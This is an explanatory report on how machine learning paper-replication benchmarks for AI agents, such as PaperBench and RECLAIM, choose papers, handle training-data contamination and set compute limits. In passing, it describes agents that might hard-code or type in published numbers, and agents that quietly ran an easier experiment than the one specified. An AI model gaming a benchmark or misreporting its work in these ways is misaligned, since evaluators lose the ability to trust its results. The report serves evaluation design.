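# Constructing machine learning paper replication tasks: choosing papers, working with authors and setting resource limits

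## What a paper replication task is

A paper replication task is a test for AI agents, which are AI models that can run commands, write files and work through a job over many steps. The agent is given a published machine learning paper and has to write the code, run the experiments and get results that agree with the paper's. A judge, usually another language model with a list of requirements, then assesses how much of this the agent did.

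Researchers build paper replication tasks to find out how much of machine learning research an AI system can do by itself. A published paper suits this purpose because researchers can check the agent's results against the published ones. A paper is also a short account of months of work, so anyone who tries to rebuild that work has to guess at settings and steps the paper leaves out.

People use "reproducing a paper" for two jobs of very different difficulty. In the first, rerunning, the agent has the original code and data, and must install the right libraries, find the right script and read off the right number. CORE-Bench tests this, and agents have nearly solved it. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)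 reports that one agent scored 100% on a corrected set of 39 tasks. In the second, rebuilding, the agent has the paper's text but none of the original code, so it must implement the method from the description. Some tasks fall in between and give the agent most of a working implementation with pieces removed. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) orders existing benchmarks by how much of the original work the agent starts with, and notes that providing more of it makes grading easier but makes the task less a test of replication.

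### PaperBench from start to finish

OpenAI's *PaperBench*, released on 2 April 2025, is a rebuilding benchmark, and later builders routinely compare their designs with it. It has 20 tasks, each based on one paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference had highlighted all 20 papers by giving them Spotlight or Oral status, and their topics range from reinforcement learning to probabilistic methods.

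In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with the paper as a PDF and as plain text, a file of instructions, and an addendum that gives clarifications from the paper's authors and states what is out of scope. In OpenAI's own runs, the agent worked on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU and had a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. It could search the internet but could not look at the official code, meaning the repository where the paper's authors published their implementation. It also did not see the rubric, the full weighted list of requirements for the paper, so it had to work out from the text which results mattered.

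The instructions exclude experiments that appear only in an appendix. They require results to follow the paper's general trends within a reasonable margin, so small numerical differences are acceptable. The agent earns partial credit, weighted by how important each piece is to the paper, so it helps to decide what to do first.

The agent submits a code repository with a script called reproduce.sh at its top level. Running this script should regenerate every result the agent wants credit for. The instructions give the example of a toy paper whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three r's. A good submission for it has a short Python program that counts the r's and a reproduce.sh that installs Python, runs the program and saves the count to a file.

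Once the agent stops, the evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine, also with an A10, and run reproduce.sh there. This reproduction run produces a log and a new set of output files. The evaluators need it because the numbers in the agent's own results folder might come from an earlier version of the code, or the agent might have typed them in. The new output files at least came from the submitted code.

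A judge then grades the submission. OpenAI used its o3-mini model, which was given the paper, the addendum and the relevant files of the submission, and marked each requirement separately as a pass or a fail. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded replication attempts on five papers by hand and compared the results. The judge was decent, though clearly below an expert, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines two kinds of error, passes that the judge missed and passes that it should not have given. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement with the human graders, and random guessing got 0.49.

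### Three kinds of requirement

Every PaperBench requirement belongs to one of three types, and the type determines what evidence the judge is given. Starace and colleagues illustrate the types with requirements for a method that predicts which examples a language model will forget during refinement.

A code development requirement is met if the source code appears to implement something correctly. For example, one requirement is that the agent has written code to generate predictions on the test set of the P3 dataset with a particular model and grade them by exact match. The judge reads the source code and does not look at any output.

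An execution requirement concerns whether something ran during the reproduction run. In this example, the code evaluating one version of the forecasting method must have run on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup in the paper's first table, and the scores must have been recorded. For this type of requirement, the judge gets the log as well as the code.

A result match requirement is about the paper's finding. In the example, the recorded scores must show that removing one term from the forecasting method, the frequency prior, lowers its average score in all setups. The judge sees the log and the files that the reproduction run created or changed, but not the source code. This seems to leave a gap, because a program that simply prints the paper's number would also print it on the clean machine. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes.

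In principle, the result match requirements would be enough, because replicating a paper means matching its results. The other two types give partial credit. Without them, an agent that wrote nearly all of the code correctly but failed at the end would score the same as one that did nothing.

The requirements form a tree. For one reinforcement learning paper in the set, the root is the requirement that the paper has been reproduced. Below it is a branch for the necessary methods, then one for the model architecture, and finally a leaf requiring that the encoder sort rewards into 32 bins in a specified way. Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and each branch scores the weighted average of the items directly below it. For example, a branch with one satisfied requirement of weight 3 and one failed requirement of weight 1 scores 75%. The root's score is the paper's score, and the benchmark's overall score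 is the average over all 20 papers.

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, and only 566 of them, about 7%, are of the result match type, though weights matter more than counts in the overall score. The best agent in OpenAI's first experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall in 2025. It earned 35.4% of the credit for code development, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for result match. The agent had written a fair amount of plausible code but got almost none of it to yield the published results, so a score of 21% did not mean that it had replicated a fifth of the papers or of their findings.

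People's scores also fell from code development to execution to result match. OpenAI recruited participants who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% overall after 48 hours of work, with 72.4% on code development, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on result match.

Those agent scores are now out of date. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 29.45% for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 and 33.73% for their own multi-agent system. *AgentTime* (October 2026) reported 40.1% for GPT-6 Astra, from only a few graded runs. These scores don't form a clean trend because the test conditions also changed. Chen and colleagues used a different judge model, and the *AgentTime* evaluators stopped the reproduction run after four hours on a faster GPU. The 40.1%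 also isn't comparable with the human score of 41.4%, which covers three papers.

An agent can also have a fairly high average partial score while fully reproducing few papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent had a partial score of 59.08% but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks.

### RECLAIM, a different design

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite choice at most of these points. Its benchmark has 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference. Instead of a long rubric, each paper has a single match target, which is one result, fixed in advance, that the agent must recover. For a paper on tuning vision-language models, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. When the target is a single number like this, the agent's figure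 must fall within the tolerance that the paper's authors state, or within 5% if they state none. The agent may use anything the authors released, and the papers are divided into three tiers according to what that includes. In the Run tier, code, data and trained model weights are all public; in the Retrain tier, the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model; in the Reimplement tier, there is no code, so the agent has to write it. Each paper comes with a GPU allocation based on the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim, up to 96 H100-hours (one H100-hour is an hour on one Nvidia H100 GPU). A language model then audits the logs and saved outputs and gives a grade from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as reproduced. It can recompute a metric from those outputs, but nobody runs the whole experiment again, so RECLAIM has no counterpart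 to PaperBench's reproduction run.

Both designs assume the published result is correct, which limits what can be learned from a failed attempt. In RECLAIM, 76 of 400 runs carried out a faithful version of the experiment but got results outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they cannot separate the agent's mistakes from random variation between runs or errors in the paper. Errors in the paper are a real possibility. They cite work published in 2019 by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded for 162.

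### The builder's decisions

A builder first has to decide where the papers come from and how recent they are. If a paper came out before a model's training data was collected, that data may include the paper's official code, and a high score could then reflect memory. Starace and colleagues thought this had most likely not affected the models of early 2025 but warned that it might affect later ones. In late 2026, the papers in PaperBench are more than two years old.

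The next step is to screen the papers. OpenAI's team, for instance, dropped those that need several machines at once. A score applies only to the papers that pass such filters. Salunkhe and colleagues criticize benchmarks that admit only papers with working public code because these benchmarks can't provide evidence about papers without it.

Then someone has to write down what counts as success, either with the papers' authors, as OpenAI did, or without them, as in RECLAIM. An author knows which results the argument depends on and which details the paper leaves out, while an outsider has to infer both, and any misreading affects the score. The criteria should be finished before the agent starts. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that quietly swaps in an easier experiment will still have code that runs and a real number, so only a metric, a data split and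 a threshold fixed beforehand will expose the swap. This failure was common in RECLAIM, where the main fault in 46 of 400 runs was that the agent ran a different experiment from the one the target specified.

Whether the agent gets the official code determines whether it is rerunning a paper's work or rebuilding it. The best agent in each RECLAIM tier reproduced 41% of the papers in Run, 27% in Retrain and 15% in Reimplement. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do. Each tier has 33 or 34 papers, so the smaller gaps could be noise, but the strongest agent tested fell from 41% with everything released to 12% without code, a drop too large to put down to chance. Blocking the code, or failing to block it properly, therefore changes the test a great deal.

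When limits on GPU use, time and money are tight, the agent has to choose what to leave out, and the score partly measures that choice. Falck and colleagues deliberately test how sensibly agents shrink an experiment. Their agents get 60 minutes and a seventh of one GPU to recreate a single figure that has been blanked out of a paper. If the full experiment won't fit, they are to run the most faithful smaller version. Generous limits don't guarantee better scores, though. RECLAIM's failed attempts used 29% of their GPU allowance on average, so most of those agents stopped with plenty left.

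The remaining decision is whether to run the submitted code. Running it is expensive, and OpenAI also offers a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge grades only the code development requirements. In the 2025 results, the agent that scored 35.4% on code development scored 1.8% on execution, which suggests that grading only code development can hide much weaker performance on execution. The judge was also least reliable on code development requirements, with an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.94 for result match.

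## Choosing the venue and the publication date

Builders usually start from the accepted papers of one or more machine learning conferences, which gives them a finite list of peer-reviewed papers on many topics. Some builders keep only the papers that a conference singled out, such as Orals or Spotlights. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, say that these honours go to the top 1 to 5% of submissions and treat them as a sign of novelty and importance.

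Peer review is especially useful for replication tasks because they treat the published result as the right answer. Partly for this reason, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took the papers for *FIRE-Bench* from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine learning conferences. They argue that peer review and later scrutiny by other researchers make the findings more reliable.

Reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments, so an accepted paper can come with broken code. Salunkhe and colleagues found several such cases in their NeurIPS 2025 set. In the public repository for a training method called LayerNorm Scaling, the method was never switched on because one line of code converted its name to lower case and another checked for it in capitals. For a second paper, on predicting links in changing networks, the released script trained without error but used a setting of 0.5 where the paper gives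 0.9. Agents noticed and repaired both faults, then reproduced the results. Acceptance at a good venue is therefore some evidence for a paper's findings, but much weaker evidence that its code works.

### Five pools of papers

ResearchGym is built from conference papers, but it doesn't test replication, because an agent can succeed with a completely different method from the paper's. The agent gets the datasets, evaluation scripts and competing methods from a paper's repository, with the paper's own method removed. It has to invent a method that beats the competing ones. One task, for example, is to find a better way to split materials science text into tokens, the small units that a language model reads. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the strongest competing method in only one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the paper's own method. The targets were reachable, since Garikaparthi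 and colleagues got close to the published scores when they put the removed methods back.

FIRE-Bench also withholds the experiment, so the agent has to design its own from the datasets and a research question taken from a published study. One question, for example, is how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. To grade the result, a language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and scores the overlap. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100.

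Wang and colleagues state that FIRE-Bench is not a direct reproducibility task, and one of their examples shows why. In a study of racial bias in medical predictions, the researchers first removed every racial cue from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. All the agents skipped the removal step, so the notes still contained hints of the patient's race. In a replication task, an agent would have read about that step in the paper.

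Nadgir and colleagues instead used published papers to measure how much an agent speeds people up. In a study accompanying their corrected version of CORE-Bench, five researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent's help and sometimes without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The study provides little evidence about whether an agent could rebuild a paper from its text.

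| Benchmark or study | Where the papers come from | Papers used | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Orals and Spotlights at ICML 2024 | 20, plus 2 workshop papers for development and a private held-out set | Replication without the official code |
| RECLAIM | A uniform sample of 1,000 from 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers | 100, plus 14 for development | Replication with whatever the authors released |
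| ResearchGym | 1,387 honoured papers of 2025 from ICLR, ICML, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language) | 5, plus 3 for development | Inventing a better method |
| FIRE-Bench | Studies of language model behaviour at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 and 2025 | 30, plus 10 from other areas | Rediscovering a finding |
| CORE-Bench follow-up study | Award-winning machine learning papers since 2011, and social science papers from the Institute for Replication | 20 | How much an agent speeds people up |

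Development papers let people adjust an agent's prompts and tools without practising on the test papers, and builders can choose them less strictly. PaperBench's two development papers come from NeurIPS 2024 workshops, and ResearchGym's three did not have to be Orals or Spotlights or free of possible contamination.

### What the choice of venue does to a score

Starace and colleagues wanted PaperBench to represent contemporary AI research, but its 8 Orals and 12 Spotlights are among the papers reviewers found most impressive. It isn't clear how this affects scores, because these papers may explain their methods more clearly than ordinary ones, but the methods may also be more elaborate.

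RECLAIM samples papers uniformly rather than by prestige, which also supports estimates about NeurIPS as a whole. Among the 687 sampled papers that Salunkhe and colleagues could fully check, 33% had public code, data and trained weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% had no code. The benchmark itself contains nearly equal numbers of each kind to make comparisons between them fair. The strongest agent reproduced 27 of the 100 papers. Weighting its success rates by how common each kind of paper is at the conference raises the figure to about 30%. This is only a rough estimate for the whole conference, because the pool leaves out papers with no preprint on arXiv, and later filters remove papers that need too much computing.

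PaperBench covers 12 of ICML's topic labels with only 20 papers. Most topics have one or two papers, though language models and deep reinforcement learning have four each. A model's overall score therefore can't show how well it would do in, say, variational inference, which has only one paper.

FIRE-Bench suggests how much the choice of topic can affect scores. Three of the agents averaged between 32 and 42 on its main set, which is entirely about the behaviour of language models, but below 25 on ten papers from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to practical work that the main set mostly avoids, such as setting up outside datasets and running heavier computations.

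A paper's field seems to matter less when the agent already has working code. Nadgir and colleagues tested 12 agent configurations on 19 tasks that involved rerunning existing code, mostly from engineering and physics, and every configuration scored at least 84%. Builders who want to draw general conclusions from a rebuilding benchmark therefore have more reason to worry about its topics than builders who only want agents to rerun code.

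### The training-cutoff argument

Builders also filter papers by date, to reduce the chance that a model saw the answer during training. This filter can fail even when a paper was published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The usual argument is that the model can't have learned from such a paper, so a good score must come from skill, but each of the argument's several premises can be false.

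One assumption is that the model's stated cutoff is accurate. OpenAI lists GPT-5's cutoff as 30 September 2024, but Wang and colleagues caution that such dates are approximate and that outsiders don't know what the training data contains.

A second premise is that the answer appeared only after the cutoff, and what counts as the answer depends on the task. PaperBench gives the agent the paper, so having seen the text before helps little. The danger is that the model has memorized the official code, which is online for almost all the papers. ResearchGym and FIRE-Bench withhold a method or finding that the paper itself reveals. A builder of a replication task therefore needs to know when the code became public, while a builder of a rediscovery task needs to know when anyone first described the idea.

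The argument also assumes that the agent can't find the answer during the attempt. An agent with a web browser can look up material published after its training cutoff, so a date filter works only if search is also restricted.

Finally, the argument depends on exposure being enough to raise the score, which is not always true. Starace and colleagues point out that the official code often doesn't cover the whole paper and isn't in the form PaperBench requires. Salunkhe and colleagues note that their hardware seldom matches the original authors', so repeating a remembered setup often fails. But they concede that RECLAIM still counts a result as a success if the model remembered how to fix a problem in the released code.

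An experiment in ResearchGym suggests how much an agent might gain from remembering only a paper's idea. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the removed method, without code or settings. On the materials science task, the run with this hint reached 83% of the published score, while the best of three ordinary runs reached 49%. On a reinforcement learning task, the run with the hint reached only about 2%, because the agent's data generator never produced any data. These are single runs, so the exact figures mean little, but the failure shows that knowing the right idea doesn't help an agent that can't implement it. Agents have become better at implementation since then, so a remembered idea may now help more.

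### Why the conference date is the wrong one

Authors often post a preprint months before the conference, and sometimes release code with it. A benchmark of NeurIPS 2025 papers can therefore contain work that was public long before the conference took place in December 2025.

arXiv numbers show the month in which each preprint first appeared. Close to half of the 100 papers on RECLAIM's list date from May or June 2025, about six months before the conference. At least four date from October to December 2024, including TabDPT, a model for data in tables, which appeared in October. If a model's training data ended in March 2025, the conference date would suggest a safety margin of about nine months, but the preprints of these four papers were public before the cutoff.

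A paper's code can change after publication. By the time of the RECLAIM runs, TabDPT's repository had been updated to load a newer model than the one in the paper, and an agent had to use an older release to match the published numbers. An agent's underlying language model could have memorized either version of the code, or neither, depending on when its training data was collected.

Garikaparthi and colleagues designed ResearchGym around the leading models of August 2025, whose cutoff they give as 30 September 2024. They accepted only papers from conferences whose proceedings came out after January 2025, then checked when each paper first appeared as a preprint. Two of the five papers, both from ICLR 2025, had gone online on 21 and 23 October 2024. This was only about three weeks after the cutoff, although the conference took place almost seven months after it, in April 2025.

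Three weeks between a model's cutoff and a paper's publication is enough if the cutoff is exact, but not for newer models with later cutoffs. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out after the models the rule was designed for. A date filter that works for one model may not work for the next, so each new model needs its own check.

### How quickly the protection expires

The useful period can be short. PaperBench's date filter, for example, lasted about four months for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025 with papers from a conference held in July 2024, which seemed recent enough at the time. By August 2025, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, which had a cutoff two months after that conference.

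The leading models of late 2026 all came out long after PaperBench's papers and code, so the rise in its scores since 2025 may reflect memorization as well as greater skill. Memorized code would probably help most with the code development requirements and less with matching the papers' results, since the agent still has to get the experiments to run.

RECLAIM never had this protection. It appeared in September 2026, nine months after the conference, and Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that all four of their agents are newer than the papers. Some delay is hard to avoid because builders need time to select papers, write requirements and test the grading. Developers keep training new models in the meantime.

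### Does contamination raise scores?

PaperBench (Starace et al.) and RECLAIM (Salunkhe et al.) did not measure how much a model's memory of a paper affects its score, so the size of the effect on those benchmarks is unknown. FIRE-Bench (Wang et al.) tested for it by comparing scores on tasks from papers published before and after each model's cutoff. It compared tasks of similar difficulty, so that high scores on easy papers would not be mistaken for memory. If memory helped a lot, scores before the cutoff should be higher at every difficulty level.

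| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2 tasks) | 42.1 (5 tasks) | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5 tasks) | 33.6 (8 tasks) | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2 tasks) | 24.8 (8 tasks) | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

Scores are higher on the older papers in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but add that this does not prove its absence. Separating the tasks by difficulty matters because six of GPT-5's seven easy tasks were in the older group. Without that separation, GPT-5 averages about 44 on the older papers and 30 on the newer ones, which could be mistaken for a sign of contamination.

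This is weak evidence either way. The groups are tiny, and GPT-5's score on medium tasks drops by 21 points, as we would expect from contamination. The comparison also uses publication dates, and some papers in the "after" group may have been available earlier as preprints.

The result is also hard to apply to replication. In FIRE-Bench a model could benefit from remembering one sentence about a finding, while in PaperBench it would need to remember a lot of code. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that has seen the paper must still write code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. But the score depends on the written conclusion, so remembering the finding could bias a model towards the right answer when its own results are unclear.

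### Ways to keep a benchmark fresh

The most direct remedy is to replace the papers regularly. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it each year from a new conference. A language model reads the candidate papers, picks out the central claim of each and checks what its authors released. People then audit only a selected pool, which was 200 papers in the first edition. FIRE-Bench's builders also plan regular additions and have prepared 60 more papers. PaperBench would be much harder to renew, because each paper's requirements took several weeks to develop with one of its authors.

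Replacing the papers with newer ones shortens their exposure but doesn't end it, because even a yearly edition will contain preprints that are a year old or more. It also makes progress harder to track, because a newer model may do better on a newer edition only because the papers are easier. Running the same agent on both editions would help show whether the model or the papers made the difference. It could also reveal contamination if one edition came before the agent's training cutoff and the other after it. But with 100 papers in each edition and a success rate around 27%, differences of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance.

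OpenAI also keeps a private set of held-out papers for PaperBench. Keeping the set private prevents outside developers from tuning their agents to those papers and keeps the requirements off the internet, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. It offers much less protection against models memorizing the papers' code. If the papers come from a public conference and their authors have released code, that code can enter a model's training data even if nobody knows the papers are part of a test. To rule this out, a builder would need papers whose code has never been public.

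RECLAIM includes 33 papers without released code. Salunkhe and colleagues consider the risk that a model saw a solution in training lower for these papers, because there was no official implementation to train on. They had a language model search the web again to confirm that no code had appeared. This protection disappears if the authors publish their code later, and someone else may have implemented the method in the meantime.

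Only 13% of the papers checked were of this kind. When an agent fails on one, nobody can look at the official code to see whether the paper left out something essential, so the low scores on these papers reflect both the agent's ability and the quality of the description. Contamination probably explains little of the gap between these scores and those on papers with everything released, because in those tasks the agent is given the code and doesn't need to remember it.

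Whichever remedy they choose, builders can record when each paper's first draft and code became public, and report scores separately for papers released before and after each model's cutoff. RECLAIM's public dataset already lists every paper's preprint number and any code links, so other researchers could do much of this for its existing results.

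## Screening papers for suitability and computing need

Many conference papers make poor replication tasks, even when they are recent and well reviewed. Some contain no experiment to repeat, and others require a model the agent can't access or a hundred GPUs. Every agent fails on such a paper, and builders learn nothing about the agents from the failures. Builders therefore check whether an outsider could repeat the work and how much computing it would take.

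### What PaperBench filtered out, and why

Starace and colleagues applied several filters to the ICML 2024 Orals and Spotlights. One removed papers whose authors seemed unlikely to collaborate. The others concern the work, and each prevents a different kind of bad task.

To pass the filter for empirical content, a paper needed at least one contribution that rests on a substantial experiment and takes non-trivial engineering to repeat. Position papers and pure theory are excluded because they give the agent no result to match. The engineering condition excludes papers whose only experiment is a few lines of code, which nearly every agent would get right. This filter probably removes few papers. Of the NeurIPS papers they could fully check, Salunkhe and colleagues classed only 5% as non-empirical, though they counted theory papers with real supporting experiments as empirical.

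Starace and colleagues also dropped papers that mainly introduce a software framework, library or tool. Such papers have no new experimental results. An agent could write a different library that does the same job just as well, and the judge would have no published number to compare it with.

The hardware filter removed papers that required training a model across several machines at once. Without it, agents would fail for lack of equipment unless the organisation running the benchmark had a computing cluster.

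PaperBench also excluded papers that depend on closed models such as GPT-4, Claude or PaLM, which people can use only through a company's service. If the company changes or retires the model, nobody can reproduce the published numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out papers that need a paid or closed service, but their reason was to keep the cost of an attempt predictable and measurable in GPU time. This removed 15 of the 200 papers they audited. PaperBench doesn't seem to have applied its rule strictly. One of its 20 papers is about adapting "black-box" language models, whose internals the user can't see, and in OpenAI's runs the agents had $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case a paper needed them.

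Screening also excluded papers that need people to supply or label new data, because an agent can't recruit participants and a new group might give different answers. Astrophysics has a similar problem with telescope time. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 20 astrophysics papers, includes papers that used new observations only if collecting them was not part of the paper's methodological contribution, so the agent can start from the data.

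Another filter was whether the paper gives enough detail to replicate the results from scratch. If an important setting is missing, an agent can fail because it guessed wrong, so the score partly measures luck. Few papers include every detail, and PaperBench's addenda supply some of what is missing. The filter favours clearly written papers, and it is hard to apply in advance because gaps often show up only when someone tries to write the code.

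Finally, everything the paper depends on had to be easy to get and reasonably stable. Starace and colleagues give an unreliable online service that changes often as an example of a dependency that fails this requirement. They could keep a paper with such a dependency if replacing it, or dropping that part of the work, left an interesting task that an agent could do. RECLAIM counts data or model weights as unavailable if they are behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request.

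A paper that passes these checks can fail them later. CORE-Bench uses packages of code and data that someone had already verified would run. But when Nadgir and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, they found four that agents could not solve, for reasons such as a dead link to a dataset. In one case, the builders had run a paper's code three times and got the same answer each time. Several agents then gave wrong answers without making any visible mistake, so the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied between runs. Builders who keep a benchmark in use for years need to repeat at least the checks on data and software.

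### Combining a language model, chance and human reading

Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, for the initial filtering. They then picked papers at random from the remaining ones and read each to catch problems the model had missed. When a paper passed, they contacted its authors, and they stopped once they had 20 papers whose authors agreed to help.

GPT-4o lets the builders screen many papers with little effort. Picking papers at random stops them from favouring ones they like or expect agents to do well on. People read only the papers that the model accepts, so they can catch ones it should have rejected but not ones it rejected by mistake. If GPT-4o tended to wrongly reject papers from one field, that field would be missing from the benchmark and nobody would know why. The builders could check for this with little extra work by reading a random sample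 of the rejected papers.

ResearchGym used a language model differently. Garikaparthi and colleagues had GPT-5 fill in a form for each of their 1,387 papers, recording details such as whether the code is public, whether the evaluation is objective and how much GPU memory the experiments need. They checked 100 of these forms by hand. Simple rules then reduced the list to 90 papers, from which people chose five. Because the forms are saved, a builder can later change a limit, say from 24 to 48 GB of memory, and reapply the rules without running the model again. But choosing five papers from 90 depended heavily on human judgement, including about which topics would make a varied set, so results on those five are weak evidence about the other 85.

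For FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues searched conference proceedings for terms such as "language model" and had GPT-4o-mini pick out the papers that mainly analyse how these models behave. This left about 50 papers. Two team members reviewed them all and kept 30.

The CORE-Bench follow-up study left more of the selection to chance. Nadgir and colleagues gave each person selecting papers a random subset in random order. That person went down the list and took papers that met the criteria until there were enough. People still had to decide whether each paper qualified, but they couldn't search the whole pool for favourites.

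### Estimating how much computing a paper needs

To screen papers by computing need, a builder has to put a number on each one. RECLAIM expresses it in H100-hours. If the authors say what hardware they used and for how long, the calculation is simple:

H100-hours = number of GPUs × hours × conversion factor

The conversion factor is the GPU's approximate speed relative to an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most often used to train large models. Salunkhe and colleagues use 0.32 for an A100, 0.15 for an A40 and 0.13 for an A10. Newer GPUs can have factors above 1, such as 2.27 for a B200.

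Their worked example is SharpZO, the vision-language method with the satellite-image target. SharpZO reports a time of 12.7 minutes on these images, or 0.2117 hours, and its code repository lists the hardware as a single A100. The estimate is 1 × 0.2117 × 0.32, or about 0.07 H100-hours, which is roughly four minutes on an H100. Even this easy case required information from both the paper and the repository.

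Only 20 of RECLAIM's 100 estimates of computing need came straight from the paper. For the rest, the builders worked from the experiment's configuration where possible, such as the model size, amount of data and number of training steps. Otherwise, they could use a similar published experiment as a guide or, as a last resort, guess the order of magnitude and note what information was missing.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. By this rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Training would then take about 300,000 seconds, or 83 H100-hours. If the job achieved only 20%, it would take 167 H100-hours. Such an estimate can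 easily be off by a factor of two because authors seldom report how efficiently their code ran.

The conversion factors also introduce error because they assume that arithmetic takes up the running time. Some experiments spend much of their time loading data or running a simulator, and a faster GPU speeds them up little. For a paper that reports 200 hours on an A100, the formula gives 64 H100-hours, which is below RECLAIM's ceiling of 96. If an H100 were no faster for that job, the paper would need the full 200 hours, well above the ceiling.

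RECLAIM's builders had a program redo the multiplication for each estimate. Of the 200 papers audited, 50 were marked for a closer look at their computing estimate, and the arithmetic check changed 13 estimates. This kind of check finds mistakes in the multiplication but not in the assumptions behind it.

Salunkhe and colleagues describe several runs in detail, so it's possible to compare some estimates with what agents used.

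| Paper | Estimate (H100-hours) | Used by the agent (H100-hours) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMI (predicting links in changing networks) | 0.64 | 2.4 | Reproduced |
| LayerNorm Scaling (training language models) | 1.00 | 6.2 | Reproduced |
| TabDPT (a model for data in tables) | 18.00 | 4.0 | Reproduced |
| Default MoE (training language models) | 35.84 | 37.2 | Not reproduced |

These are only four runs, and the agents' figures include debugging and the time they held a GPU while deciding what to do next, which the estimates leave out. The agent working on LayerNorm Scaling also trained a second model for comparison. Still, agents needed about six times the estimate in one case and less than a quarter of it in another.

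RECLAIM can tolerate errors of this size because it uses the estimates only to sort papers into three bands, with upper limits of 8, 32 and 96 H100-hours. The agent may use up to the limit of the paper's band, so it gets 8 H100-hours for SharpZO, more than 100 times the estimate. Setting tighter limits requires better estimates, and a short trial run is one way to get them. Nadgir and colleagues, who wanted the computing for each paper to take less than 45 minutes, allowed this kind of test. If a progress bar showed 10% after ten minutes, the whole job would take about 100 minutes, so the paper was excluded.

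### Testing the cheapest experiment that supports the claim

A paper's headline results usually come from its largest model or full set of tests. If builders required agents to reproduce those results, they would have to reject many papers for needing too much compute. Salunkhe and colleagues instead look for the configuration that needs the least compute but still supports the paper's central claim, and make its result the target for agents to match.

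Builders who choose a smaller experiment must also choose a target score that the experiment can produce. If a paper reports an average over 19 test sets and the builder uses only ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the target must be the paper's ImageNet score rather than the average.

This approach makes most papers affordable to replicate. Among the papers eligible for RECLAIM, the median estimated computing need was 3.95 H100-hours, which costs about $8 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. Public model weights reduce the computing need further.

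Choosing the experiment that needs the least computing may mean testing a weaker claim than the paper's main one. SharpZO mainly claims that its method improves the tuning of vision-language models, but the target to match is one accuracy figure on one dataset. An agent can reach that figure without showing that SharpZO is better than any other method.

LayerNorm Scaling shows that this can matter in practice. The paper proposes a change to the design of large language models, and the match target comes from a model with only 130 million parameters. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the paper, the change lowers perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76, which is the target. The agent got 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. The auditor counted the paper as reproduced, with a score of 8 out of 10, and noted the smaller gap as a deviation in a single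 run. But although the agent reproduced the number, it provided very little evidence for the claim, because the improvement shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. The agent's result without the change was slightly closer to the target than its result with it, and both were within RECLAIM's default tolerance of 5%.

Builders can reduce this problem by making the comparison the target. In 21 of RECLAIM's 100 papers, the agent's result has to beat a stated baseline, while 62 have a single number as the target. A stronger test would require the agent to run both the new method and the old one and find a difference of about the right size. For a method that involves training, this can roughly double the computing need, and each method may have to be run several times because results vary randomly between runs.

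Comparisons don't solve the problem of scale, though. A method may help a small model and do nothing for a large one, and some papers study what happens as models grow. The best argument for using the experiment that needs the least compute is that the authors published it as support for their claim, so an agent that can't reproduce it is unlikely to reproduce a larger one. This makes it a reasonable test of agents, but a success only partly confirms the paper's claim.

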